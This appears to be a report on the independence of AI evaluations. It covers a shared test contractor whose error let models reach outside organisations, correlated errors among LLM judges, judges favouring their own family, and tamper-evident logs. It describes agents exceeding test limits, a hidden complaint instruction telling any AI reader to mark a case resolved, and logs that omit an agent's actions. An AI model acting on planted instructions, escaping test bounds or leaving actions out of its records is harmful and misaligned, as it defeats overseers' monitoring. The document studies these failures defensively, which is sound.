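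An evaluator that doesn't control the scoring may be unable to correct it. In July 2025, automated graders disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grading model. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. Adan and colleagues note that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the graders. However, lack of control can't be the whole explanation, because Japan co-led the February exercise and Japanese had the highest disagreement rate in it, at 18.9%.

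Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant lead the work on at least one category of harm or family of tasks, including the scoring. Participants would also get direct access to models and computing power under written, multi-year terms, and could publish separately. Results can be harder to compare if every institute scores its own tasks, which is a good reason to keep some tasks and scoring rules common to all.

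The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has since written guidance for outside evaluators. Its *Best Practice* acknowledges that these evaluators will often be short of resources. It advises checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample, which could have revealed the problem with Kiswahili. But the guidance covers only existing tests, so it won't help evaluators when no existing test covers their local risks.

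### A contractor shared by several developers

Rich companies can also depend on someone else's test infrastructure. Irregular, an Israeli company with about 50 employees, builds simulated computer systems in which AI developers can measure their models' hacking skills. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed that their models had reached real outside organisations during tests linked to Irregular.

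The accounts agree that there was a configuration error but differ over who was responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, blamed a misunderstanding between the company and its contractor, Irregular, and said that better checks on either side might have prevented the incidents. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) referred only to a misconfiguration inside a third party's environment. OpenAI (2026) also described a misconfiguration in the testing environment. Meta blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", according to *Meta AI model accesses internet to hack into a company* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026).

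Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* reports Google's position that its incident caused no damage and includes an interview with Irregular's founders. Dan Lahav, the chief executive, admitted "one failure on our end", a configuration error in an environment that runs models from several developers. His co-founder, Omer Nevo, said one of Anthropic's incidents also resulted partly from instructions that Anthropic had given its model and that Irregular couldn't see.

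Irregular published a fuller reply, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in August. The company said the customers' disclosures all concerned one issue, which came from a single test scenario and which it had fixed before the first disclosure. Incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Irregular said it had no evidence of a breach of its customers' own systems, and that the affected parties had been told. It promised more manual review, fresh checks before each run and clearer agreements with customers about how each test works.

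The claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of three incidents, each involving a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the incident that several of its customers shared, but it didn't make this clear or give a total. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward objected that a shared cause doesn't turn several incidents into one, and that an outside reader could not test any of the post's claims. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It may be able to explain some of the differences.

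When several developers use the same contractor, one mistake can affect all their tests. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. A buyer comparing tests of four developers' models might think that four separate checks supported the comparison, when all four relied on one environment. Irregular's error probably had little effect on average scores, because it led to so few incidents. But a mistake in a shared scoring rule could change every developer's results, and comparing those results with one another would not reveal it.

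Knowledge of the mistake was also concentrated, so a developer that hadn't reviewed its own runs had to wait for the contractor, Irregular, to tell it. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but neither it nor Irregular noticed the error until July. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 past runs because OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident, the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) reports that Irregular also told Meta.

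The public had to wait longer. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular, still investigating in early August, declined to say whether the error had affected other clients. Google's disclosure followed in September. Irregular says it timed its August post to follow its customers' public comments, out of respect for their processes. Suppliers often show clients this courtesy, but here the clients were also the companies whose models Irregular was testing.

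Using a specialist has advantages. Anthropic says that outside partners offer more varied scenarios than it could build alone, and a single repair can protect every customer. Running one's own tests does not prevent accidents either. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute found that agents had gone beyond the limits of a test it was running itself. It detected the problem three days after the test began, and its public report gave the number of incidents and named the models. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and was able to resume most evaluation work by October. The institute could decide for itself when to stop and what to publish, whereas Irregular's customers depended on a supplier for part of the evidence.

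Better contracts could reduce this dependence. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment and whether other customers shared it. The contractor would have to warn every customer whose tests used a faulty component, even if it found the fault during someone else's test. Customers could also ask it to check which of their past runs the fault had affected. Under such a clause, the bank could learn that another client had found the grading tool misreading dates. The bank would still have to trust the contractor's answer unless it had its own copy of the run records.

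## Evaluators that share models and tools with the system they test

Several developers relied on the contractor Irregular's test environment, so one configuration error affected all of them. An evaluator can create a similar weakness by testing a system with tools that share its components. The bank's evaluator did this when it graded the complaints assistant's replies with a model from the same family as the assistant.

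### Why a similar grader misses the same faults

Suppose the assistant miscounts the months and tells a customer that the ombudsman deadline has passed. Models from the same family often learn from much of the same data and have similar training. A grader from the assistant's family may therefore make the same mistake and mark the reply correct, even if nobody has pressured the evaluator.

An attacker can also exploit a model shared by the system and its evaluator. A customer could hide an instruction in a complaint that tells any AI reading it to mark the case as resolved. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that text that hijacks one model tends to deceive a monitor from the same family.

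The shared part may also be a tool. If a connector swaps the day and month in the date of the bank's letter, a second tool that reads the letter through the same connector starts from the same wrong date as the assistant. It could calculate correctly from that date and still confirm the wrong deadline.

### The chance that both miss

Let *pA* be the share of complaints on which the assistant gets the deadline wrong, and *pB* the share on which the grader would make an error. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, both would fail on *pA* × *pB* of complaints. If *pA* and *pB* were each 10%, both would fail on 1% of complaints.

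To allow for related errors, score each of them 1 on a complaint it gets wrong and 0 otherwise. The correlation between the two scores, *ρ*, is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. For scores of 0 and 1, the covariance is the chance that both miss minus *pA* × *pB*, and the standard deviations are √(*pA*(1 − *pA*)) and √(*pB*(1 − *pB*)). Rearranging gives

Pr(both miss) = *pA pB* + *ρ* √(*pA*(1 − *pA*) *pB*(1 − *pB*)).

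The table applies this formula to an assistant and a grader that each miss 10%.

| Correlation *ρ* | Both miss | Share of the assistant's errors that the grader catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.44 | About 5% | About half |
| 1 | 10% | None |

The grader is equally accurate in all three rows, so testing the grader on its own would not show how many of the assistant's errors it will catch for the bank.

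### How many evaluators a panel is worth

The evaluator might add more graders and take a vote. Suppose there are *n* graders, each of which misses a share *p*, and every pair has the same correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average miss rate on a fault is

(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For independent graders, the second bracket would be 1. The effective number of evaluators is the number of independent graders that would give the same variance:

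effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

For nine graders, the effective number falls from nine to one as their correlation rises from 0 to 1. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*ρ*, so it never exceeds two for graders with a correlation of 0.5.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Acting as judges, the models each read 1,000 pairs of sentences and voted on whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

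The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.440, equivalent to 1.99 independent judges. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the correlation of about 0.44 in the table above from a rounded figure of two votes.

The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, barely better than its best member's 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

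Ambiguity does not explain most of the correlation, although some of these pairs are ambiguous enough that a judge might reasonably disagree with the majority of people. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among pairs that had divided people to a similar degree, the average correlation fell to 0.06. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Newer models are more accurate but don't seem to be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the formula, these three judges from three companies were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

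Ignoring this correlation can make a weak result look conclusive. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges compared 100 pairs of answers. Treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations gave a test statistic of 2.03, just above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. Treating each pair as one observation gave 1.52. For one category of questions, 28% of the samples they drew showed a significant difference only under the first method. A buyer comparing two products could therefore prefer one based on votes that largely repeat each other.

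The effective number describes variance and does not predict how often a panel will be right. Hossain and colleagues warn that three or four judges could not simply replace a panel with an effective number of 3.5. The formula also treats every pair of graders alike, so the average correlation can hide a serious weakness that a few graders share.

### Common causes and the Knight and Leveson experiment

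Engineers studied common-cause failures, such as a flood that disables both a pump and its backup, long before anyone used language models as judges. The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that have such a common cause. If a pump fails 100 times and five of those failures would also have disabled the backup, its beta factor is 0.05.

Software engineers once hoped to avoid common causes of failure through N-version programming. Separate teams each write their own version of the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system accepts the majority output. Airbus used two versions to control the slats and flaps of its A310. The expected gain in reliability depends on the teams making unrelated mistakes.

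Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

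The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program. Of the students' programs, 23 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases. Eight programs failed together on two of the cases.

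About half of the faults the researchers found affected more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one of the possible arrangements. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so a shared background at one university does not explain these errors.

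Knight and Leveson tested one small problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming could be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. For AI evaluation, the experiment shows that people can independently make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Ghanem and Al-Bander expect AI evaluators to do worse, since many share components from the start.

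Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again. If one model writes every version, its tendencies may become another common cause of failure.

### When adding graders stops helping

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the beta factor to AI evaluators with a simple model. Some faults, a share *γ* of all cases, defeat every system built on the shared components. On the remaining cases, each system misses independently with probability *q*. Its overall miss rate is

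*p* = *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*q*,

and the chance that *k* systems all miss is

*γ* + (1 − *γ*)*qᵏ*.

Each extra grader makes the second term smaller but leaves *γ* unchanged, so adding similar graders cannot reduce the chance of a missed fault below *γ*. With *p* = 10% and a correlation of 0.44, *γ* is about 4.6%, which gives a beta factor (*γ*/*p*) of 0.46. Under the safety standard IEC 61508, the expected beta factor for diverse programmable electronics is roughly 0.005 to 0.05.

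This result depends on an assumption that the correlation cannot confirm. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that many patterns of error produce the same correlation between pairs of systems. For example, faults may range gradually from easy to hard to detect, so that most systems miss the hardest faults but no fault is certain to be missed by every system. Ghanem and Al-Bander accepted the objection and published a comparison. The table adds the figures for independent errors and counts the assistant as the first system, so "3" means the assistant and two graders.

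| Systems that all miss | Independent errors | Some faults defeat every system | Faults vary smoothly in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

The last two columns match for one and two systems, so data on pairs can't distinguish them. The correlation therefore sets only an upper limit on the floor, which could be from zero to 4.6%. Testing three systems at once would start to separate the two patterns, but a third pattern, with a floor of 1%, gives 3.33% and would be hard to tell from no floor.

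Kohli's published counts allow a rough check of the two models. The nine judges had an average error rate of 32% and a correlation of 0.391. From those figures, the model with a floor predicts that all nine would be wrong on about 158 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and all nine right on 116. The model of varying difficulty comes closer, predicting about 47 and 288 against actual counts of 51 and 290.

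So on that task, extra judges probably kept reducing the chance that every judge missed an error, but slowly. In the table's last column, eight correlated graders do about as well for the assistant as one fully independent grader would. These calculations also assume that a single grader's objection is enough to catch a fault. A majority vote can overrule the one grader that detected it, and acting on every objection produces more false alarms.

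A labelling task can't rule out that, for other kinds of fault, some error would remain however many graders were added. For example, a hidden instruction that works on every model in a family would fool every grader from that family. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors were concentrated in a smaller group of judges, the average correlation could fall even as the majority vote became less reliable. An evaluator therefore needs to know which faults its graders miss together, as well as how correlated their errors are on average.

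### Judges that favour their own family

A grader may also see a fault and excuse it because the reply resembles its own work. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) looked for this self-preference in conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, wrote 3,000 messages and then graded all of them from 0 to 5.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave its own messages an average score of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them an average of 3.16. Keeman and Keeman call this gap of 0.99 (calculated before rounding) a self-preference premium. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored their own messages about 0.12 below the other judges' average, which they interpret as mild self-criticism.

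These gaps don't separate favouritism from general leniency. Across all the messages, Gemini's scores were about 0.7 above the average of the other two judges, so most of its 0.99 gap on its own messages may reflect leniency. Claude's scores as a judge were about 0.6 below the others' overall but only 0.12 below on its own messages. That could also be self-preference, unless Claude's messages were good enough that the judges had less to disagree about.

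The differences in which replies the judges marked as failures are more worrying. Gemini failed 9.7% of the replies to people in crisis, and Claude failed 30.8%. Gemini described one reply to a person with the means of self-harm at hand as "exemplary". A psychologist who rated 173 of the messages also scored crisis replies much lower than Gemini did, by nearly two points on average. Other experts should repeat the comparison, because the psychologist was the study's only human rater and had helped design the scale, and because Keeman and Keeman were building a rival judge.

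Averaging the judges' scores does not remove this kind of blind spot. If two judges give a dangerous reply 1 out of 5 and a third gives it 5, the average is 2.3, which passes a cut-off of 2. An evaluator could instead have a person review any reply that at least one judge scores very low. On the simpler question of whether a human should step in, the three judges agreed well and tended to err on the side of caution.

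### Agreement that comes from the scoring rubric

Judges can also agree because they share a rubric, the list of qualities they must score. Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 grade the writing of 32 models on 100 tasks. With a common rubric, the judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation on individual pieces of writing was only 0.72. A leaderboard can therefore look very reliable even when the individual grades behind it are much less reliable.

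In a smaller test on the output of two models, each judge wrote its own rubric, and the correlation fell to about 0.24. Giving the judges only five common headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity), and letting them write their own criteria under each, restored 62% of the total agreement.

The drop to 0.24 does not prove that the earlier agreement was meaningless. Judges with different rubrics are partly measuring different things, so they would disagree even if each applied its own rubric perfectly. But agreement under a common rubric is weak evidence that the rubric covers what matters.

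In one of the writing tasks, a model wrote an investment pitch for a company offering for-profit school tutoring in China. All three judges scored it above 9 out of 10, and none accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. Song and colleagues then asked the judges to recall relevant facts and write a new rubric before grading. Claude's score fell from 9.3 to 6.5 and GPT's fell to 3.7, but Gemini still gave the pitch 9.9. Claude and GPT apparently had information about the ban but did not use it when they first graded the pitch.

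The bank could have the same problem if its integrator supplied a rubric covering politeness, clarity and completeness. Three graders from three companies using that rubric might all rate a reply excellent without checking the deadline it gives.

### What a different vendor, a person or a fixed rule adds

Evidence is mixed on whether using judges from different vendors reduces shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling online shopping products, found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli found a gap of only 0.05 on the main dataset, and the most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, which come from different vendors. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference among leading models, with 0.40 between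 three Gemini models and 0.42 between models from different providers.

Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation more. On RewardBench, the correlation between a leading model and a smaller open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, averaged 0.07. The leading models were wrong on about 11% of the pairs and the smaller ones on 34%. By the joint-miss formula, two leading models with a correlation of 0.42 would both be wrong on 5.3% of the pairs, while a leading model and a smaller one would both be wrong on 4.8%, despite the smaller model's higher error rate.

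However, the smaller model would also object to about 33% of the pairs on which the leading model was right, and someone would have to review those objections. In a vote, adding five smaller models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. Smaller models are therefore more useful for finding cases that need review than for outvoting better judges.

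A human reviewer shares no model, training data or filter with the assistant. Kohli estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, about twice the figure for the nine models. This comparison is biased in favour of people, because the majority human label was counted as the right answer, so a majority of people could never be wrong on the same item. In real work, reviewers may all struggle with the same confusing complaint. They will also repeat the assistant's error if their screen shows the date from the faulty connector.

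A deterministic check is a fixed rule that gives the same output for the same input. For example, a short program could add six months to the date of the bank's letter and compare the result with the assistant's reply. This avoids the risk that a model acting as evaluator will misread a sentence, follow a hidden instruction or favour text from its own model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want such checks on the facts that matter most. But if the program receives the wrong date, it will calculate the wrong deadline. The check also fails if its author and the person who set up the assistant both mistakenly believe that the limit is three months.

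| Second check | Errors it can help to catch | Errors it may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Model from another vendor | Weaknesses and preferences specific to one model family | Hard cases, a poor rubric, wrong data |
| Human reviewer | Errors that come from the models or their filters | Confusing cases, a poor rubric, wrong data |
| Deterministic check | Any breach of the rule it tests | Wrong data, a wrong rule |

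A deterministic check also misses faults outside its rule, such as a rude or misleading reply that gives the right date. The bank's evaluator could use the program to check every deadline, another vendor's model to check the rest of each reply, and a person to review disagreements and a random sample of the replies that passed both checks. Whoever reviews the sample should take the date from the original letter, not from the connector.

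The evaluator can also measure how much its graders share with the assistant instead of guessing from their brand names. It needs complaints whose answers people have established independently, including some that the assistant gets wrong. In Kohli's data, the effective number settled after about 200 items. A rare fault would need a larger set or planted examples, because 200 ordinary complaints may not include it.

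## Who controls the records an evaluation rests on

The bank's evaluator reads the assistant's replies, and the dates and documents behind them, in logs that the integrator keeps. If those logs are wrong or incomplete, the evaluator can reach the wrong conclusion even if it chooses better graders.

Those logs can mislead even if the integrator is honest. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 records from software that runs AI agents and found 33 that would mislead a reader. Some attributed the software's own messages to the model, and others left out tool calls the model had made. All but two of the 33 came from one program, SWE-agent, so the rate may reflect that program more than logs in general.

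### Four kinds of record

Ghanem and Al-Bander sort records into four kinds by who could alter or invent them unnoticed, and use the result as one part of an audit's score.

| Kind of record | In the bank's case | Who could still alter or invent it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own account | The assistant's summary of how it handled a complaint | The assistant, the integrator, the host and the model's provider |
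| Ordinary logs | The integrator's database of questions and replies | The integrator, the host and the model's provider |
| Signed records in an externally witnessed log | The same entries, with fingerprints that outsiders have countersigned | Whoever creates the entries, but only before they enter the log |
| Records from attested computing | Entries from software that the processor has identified | Someone who breaks the secure hardware or compromises its maker |

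A system's own account is the weakest evidence, because the assistant could report that it had checked the date on every letter when it had not. In *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, Ku and Siddiqui (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which two Llama models each decided 50 cases three times, with randomness set as low as possible. In 38 of the 100 combinations of model and case, the decision stayed the same but the wording of the reasons changed. Different words can express the same reason, so this doesn't show that the explanations were false. Ku and Siddiqui would still record a generated explanation as something the model wrote, not as evidence of why it reached the decision.

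The software around the model writes ordinary logs, so the assistant can't edit the record of what it did, but an engineer at the integrator with the right password can. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically but, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, it doesn't require logs that reveal tampering.

### How signatures and witnesses work

Tamper-evident records depend on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character. To sign a record, its author combines the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since.

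The integrator's signature protects a record from changes by anyone else, but the integrator could correct a wrong deadline in an old entry and sign it again. Chaining the entries makes this harder. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the links after it. The integrator could still recompute and re-sign the whole chain, and an outsider can detect that only by comparing the new chain with a hash saved from the original.

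A witnessed log makes saving such hashes routine. Software combines the hashes of all the entries, two at a time, until a single hash (the root) represents the entire log. The integrator publishes a new root at regular intervals. Outside witnesses check that the longer log contains the earlier one unchanged, and countersign the root. The evaluator can then confirm that a particular reply is in the log without seeing any other customer's complaint, using about 16 hashes for a log of 40,000 replies.

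A dishonest operator might keep two logs and show them to different readers. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recording system for AI agents that guards against this by having independent witnesses countersign each log root before a reader accepts it. The IETF, which develops internet standards, is drafting a common interface for services that register signed statements and issue receipts for them.

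The witnesses have to be independent of the integrator, since a witness the integrator controls could countersign a rewritten log. Even independent witnesses don't see what the assistant tells customers. If the assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline and the integrator enters a corrected reply before publishing the next root, the log will preserve a reply the customer never received.

### What attestation adds

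Attested computing makes it much harder to invent an entry. The software runs in an enclave, a protected area that the machine's owner should not be able to read or change. The processor hashes the code and settings in the enclave and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.

The evaluator compares that hash with the hash published for the approved software. It then confirms that the key on the records belongs to the enclave, and checks each record's signature and its place in the witnessed log. A reply an engineer typed in afterwards would not have a valid signature.

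Attestation identifies the code that ran but doesn't show that the code worked correctly. If the approved software includes the connector that swaps the day and month, the enclave will produce an authentic record of a wrong deadline. The integrator could also feed invented complaints to the genuine software. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and gave no warning. Attesting the package would not have revealed this, so they want the record to list the rules actually in force.

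### Unaltered records can be incomplete

All these protections preserve only what someone recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly doesn't promise that every event reaches the recorder.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example. A firm claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists only three emails with attachments sent in March. The firm's mail gateway, the server that all outgoing email must pass through, recorded four from the agent's account.

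Zhao argues that the agent's log alone could never have proved the firm's claim that every email the agent sent was approved. Suppose the agent sent three approved emails in March. The log would be identical if the agent had also sent an unapproved email and left it out, so examining the log can't show which happened. Signatures don't help, because the omission changes no entry. Disproving the claim is easier, since it takes only one email that the agent certainly sent and a complete list of approvals that doesn't include it. The fourth email doesn't meet that test, because a person may have sent it from the same account.

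Zhao also cites a preprint that tested this on 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in agents' records. When the agent's own software kept the log, a hash chain over it flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The bank could keep its own count of the replies it delivers. Suppose it delivers 40,000 in a month, but the integrator's log contains only 39,950, of which 10 give a wrong deadline. The logged error rate is 0.025%, but if all 50 missing replies were also wrong, the true rate would be 0.15%, six times as high. The bank should also look for log entries that match no delivered reply, since someone may have invented them.

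Numbering events can help reveal missing ones where no second record exists. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for recording AI agents in which separate monitoring components number every event on each channel they watch, so a missing event leaves a gap in the sequence. The numbering doesn't reveal actions an agent takes through an unwatched channel.

Records can also be incomplete because of an unnoticed technical limit. Ghanem and Al-Bander relay measurements by Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification infrastructure provider. Certisyn had observed 3,413 public web addresses 4,734 times, storing a hash of what each returned. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of their content. For 74 of these, the reading was exactly 8,388,608 bytes long, the most its software would accept. The other eight involved compressed data that the software had cut off at the same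 limit. A hash of a partial reading is genuine, and witnesses can countersign it, but it is evidence only about the part the software read.

In the other measurement, 294 of the 298 pages whose hash changed between readings kept the same number of bytes. A check that recorded only length would have missed those changes, and it would also miss an edit to the bank's leaflet from "6 months" to "3 months".

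Certisyn's figures describe its own system and concern web pages, so they don't show how often AI evaluation logs are incomplete. The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, since a patent disclosure to the IETF shows that it has applied for a US patent on a way of anchoring attestations in public ledgers. The bank's evaluator can still use the same warning sign. If the integrator's export contains exactly 10,000 rows, the evaluator should ask whether the software stopped exporting at that limit.

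### Declaring what a record covers

Hillier proposed a declaration of scope, which Ghanem and Al-Bander have adopted for every record that a conclusion depends on. It states:

- whether the observation finished;
- which population the record comes from;
- what it excludes, with a reason for each type of exclusion.

The integrator might declare that its export finished, that it covers all written replies sent in October, and that it excludes 200 replies containing medical details. Without a declaration, the evaluator may draw conclusions only about the replies it saw. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the declaration separate from their tampering grade because a record can be altered or incomplete without being both.

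*Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) proposes a longer declaration that also names the components and interfaces it covers, the limits on collection, a cutoff time and who checks the evidence. The declaration fixes in advance which stages of a process the records should cover, so nobody can drop a stage later because its records are missing.

The integrator could make a false declaration, but a specific statement is easier to test than silence. The evaluator could compare the number of October replies with the bank's own count and ask to see a sample of the 200 exclusions. Zhao would also have the parties agree on the exact claim, the period, the necessary records, who writes them and the rule for deciding, all before anyone examines the evidence. If a necessary record is then lost, the claim may be "undecidable", and the auditor reports the loss as a separate failing. An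 integrator that lost a month of logs could not use their absence as evidence that the month had no errors.

### When the model is no longer available

A customer might dispute an assistant's reply long after the provider has retired the model behind it. Ku and Siddiqui report 22 model retirements at three providers, with a median of about 16 months between release and retirement. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years and the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise for the logs. Neither rule requires them to keep the model available. A regulator investigating a complaint two years later could therefore have the documentation but neither the logs nor the model.

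An intact record can show what the assistant replied and, if the integrator kept them, which instructions and documents it used. But if the customer claims that she would have got the right deadline had her English been better, testing that claim requires either the original model or the results of paired tests, done while the model was still running, that used the same complaint in fluent and broken English.

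A replacement model is a poor substitute for a retired one. When the hosting company Groq was retiring Llama 3.3 70B, it recommended OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B to the model's users. After their experiment, Ku and Siddiqui compared the two models on 50 cases that each had to approve or decline. Their decisions differed on 19 cases (38%), and in 18 of those GPT-OSS declined what Llama had approved. The models had run with different settings and the comparison was made after the fact, so 38% is not a general rate. By contrast, repeating a case on the same model changed the decision in only 2 of 100 model-case combinations in each of the two model families.

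The same problem affects the evaluator's grading model. If the provider retires that model, nobody can find out how it would have graded replies it wasn't given. Ku and Siddiqui therefore recommend keeping the raw outputs, prompts, settings and exact model version, and running any foreseeable comparisons while the model is still available.

### Labelling checks under common control

Someone also has to check the stored records, and the integrator might give that job to a sister company. Under Ku and Siddiqui's rule, a checker that shares administrative control with whoever produced the decision or compiled the records must label its result as non-independent, or as verification under common control, and disclose what remains uncertain as a result.

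To avoid the label, the checker needs more than a different company name. It must sign the result with a key that neither the producer nor the compiler controls, and the signature also shows that the checker took part. Ku and Siddiqui regard a check under common control as a different kind of claim, not a lower degree of independence. The sister company may well find real errors, but the bank's committee should treat its report as the integrator's internal review.

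### Costs and limits

Attested computing requires trust in the hardware maker instead of the integrator. Attackers have sometimes extracted secrets from enclaves through side channels, such as patterns in timing or memory use. Verifiable inference would remove the need to trust the hardware maker by proving mathematically that a particular model produced a particular output. Ghanem and Al-Bander judge that it isn't practical yet for models as large as the leading ones. Keeping its own count of delivered replies would probably cost the bank less than either method, and would reveal omissions that neither can detect.

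Better records also create a confidentiality problem. Complaints contain names, debts and sometimes medical details, which are hard to delete from a log that nobody can secretly alter. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and lets the operator disclose individual events. Zhao would limit the second record to the fields that the decision rule needs, and restrict who can access it and how long it is stored.

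Ghanem and Al-Bander would require tamper-evidence only for the records that a conclusion depends on. But someone then has to decide in advance which records those are. For example, the date that the connector passed to the assistant may seem trivial until it causes a customer to miss the ombudsman's deadline.

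## Scoring independence by its weakest part

The bank's evaluator has problems with its pay, its grading model and its records. In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a protocol that marks an audit from 0 to 3 on each kind of independence and uses the lowest mark as the overall grade. They revised the paper in November, after two outsiders responded to it.

### Three marks from 0 to 3

Principal independence (P) depends on who controls and pays the evaluator. Substrate independence (S) depends on which technical components the evaluator shares with the system, including its toolchain (the connectors, search tools and other software that a model uses). Evidence independence (E) depends on who could alter the records.

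| Mark | P | S | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | Same model family, prompts, filters, toolchain and hosting | The system's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model, but a shared toolchain | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the evaluated party hires and pays | A different vendor and toolchain | Signed records in an externally witnessed log |
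| 3 | An evaluator with enforceable access that a regulator, insurer or other third party appoints and pays | Models from several vendors, plus a deterministic check on the most important facts, with all components disclosed | Records from attested computing or verifiable inference |

S cannot exceed 1 if either side withholds details of its components. Two products with different brand names may run on the same model, so Ghanem and Al-Bander treat an unknown component as a shared one. They expect vendors to object. The rule can give an open evaluator a low score because the integrator withholds details, but a buyer that insists on a score of 2 would give the integrator a reason to disclose more.

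A conclusion's E is the lowest mark among the records it depends on. Suppose the integrator keeps all 40,000 replies from a month in a witnessed log, but the dates of the bank's letters are in an ordinary database. A conclusion about deadlines needs both records, so its E is 1, the database's mark.

The marks for P are coarse. Testers who report to a risk officer instead of the head of product fit neither 1 nor 2. METR and Faculty would probably both get a 2 for their work at Anthropic, even though Faculty's parent company takes money from Anthropic and METR does not. METR would not get a 3 because it has no legal right of access.

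### The seven steps

The protocol has seven steps:

1. List the system's components, tools, permissions and memory, and do the same for any AI that helps to evaluate it.
2. Use contracts and payment records to map who deploys, pays, hosts and can instruct each party. This gives P.
3. Compare the two sides' models, filters, toolchains and hosting. This gives S.
4. Collect the records that the conclusion will depend on and mark each one. This gives E.
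5. Test the system against a stated list of threats, using technology that would score at least 1 for S.
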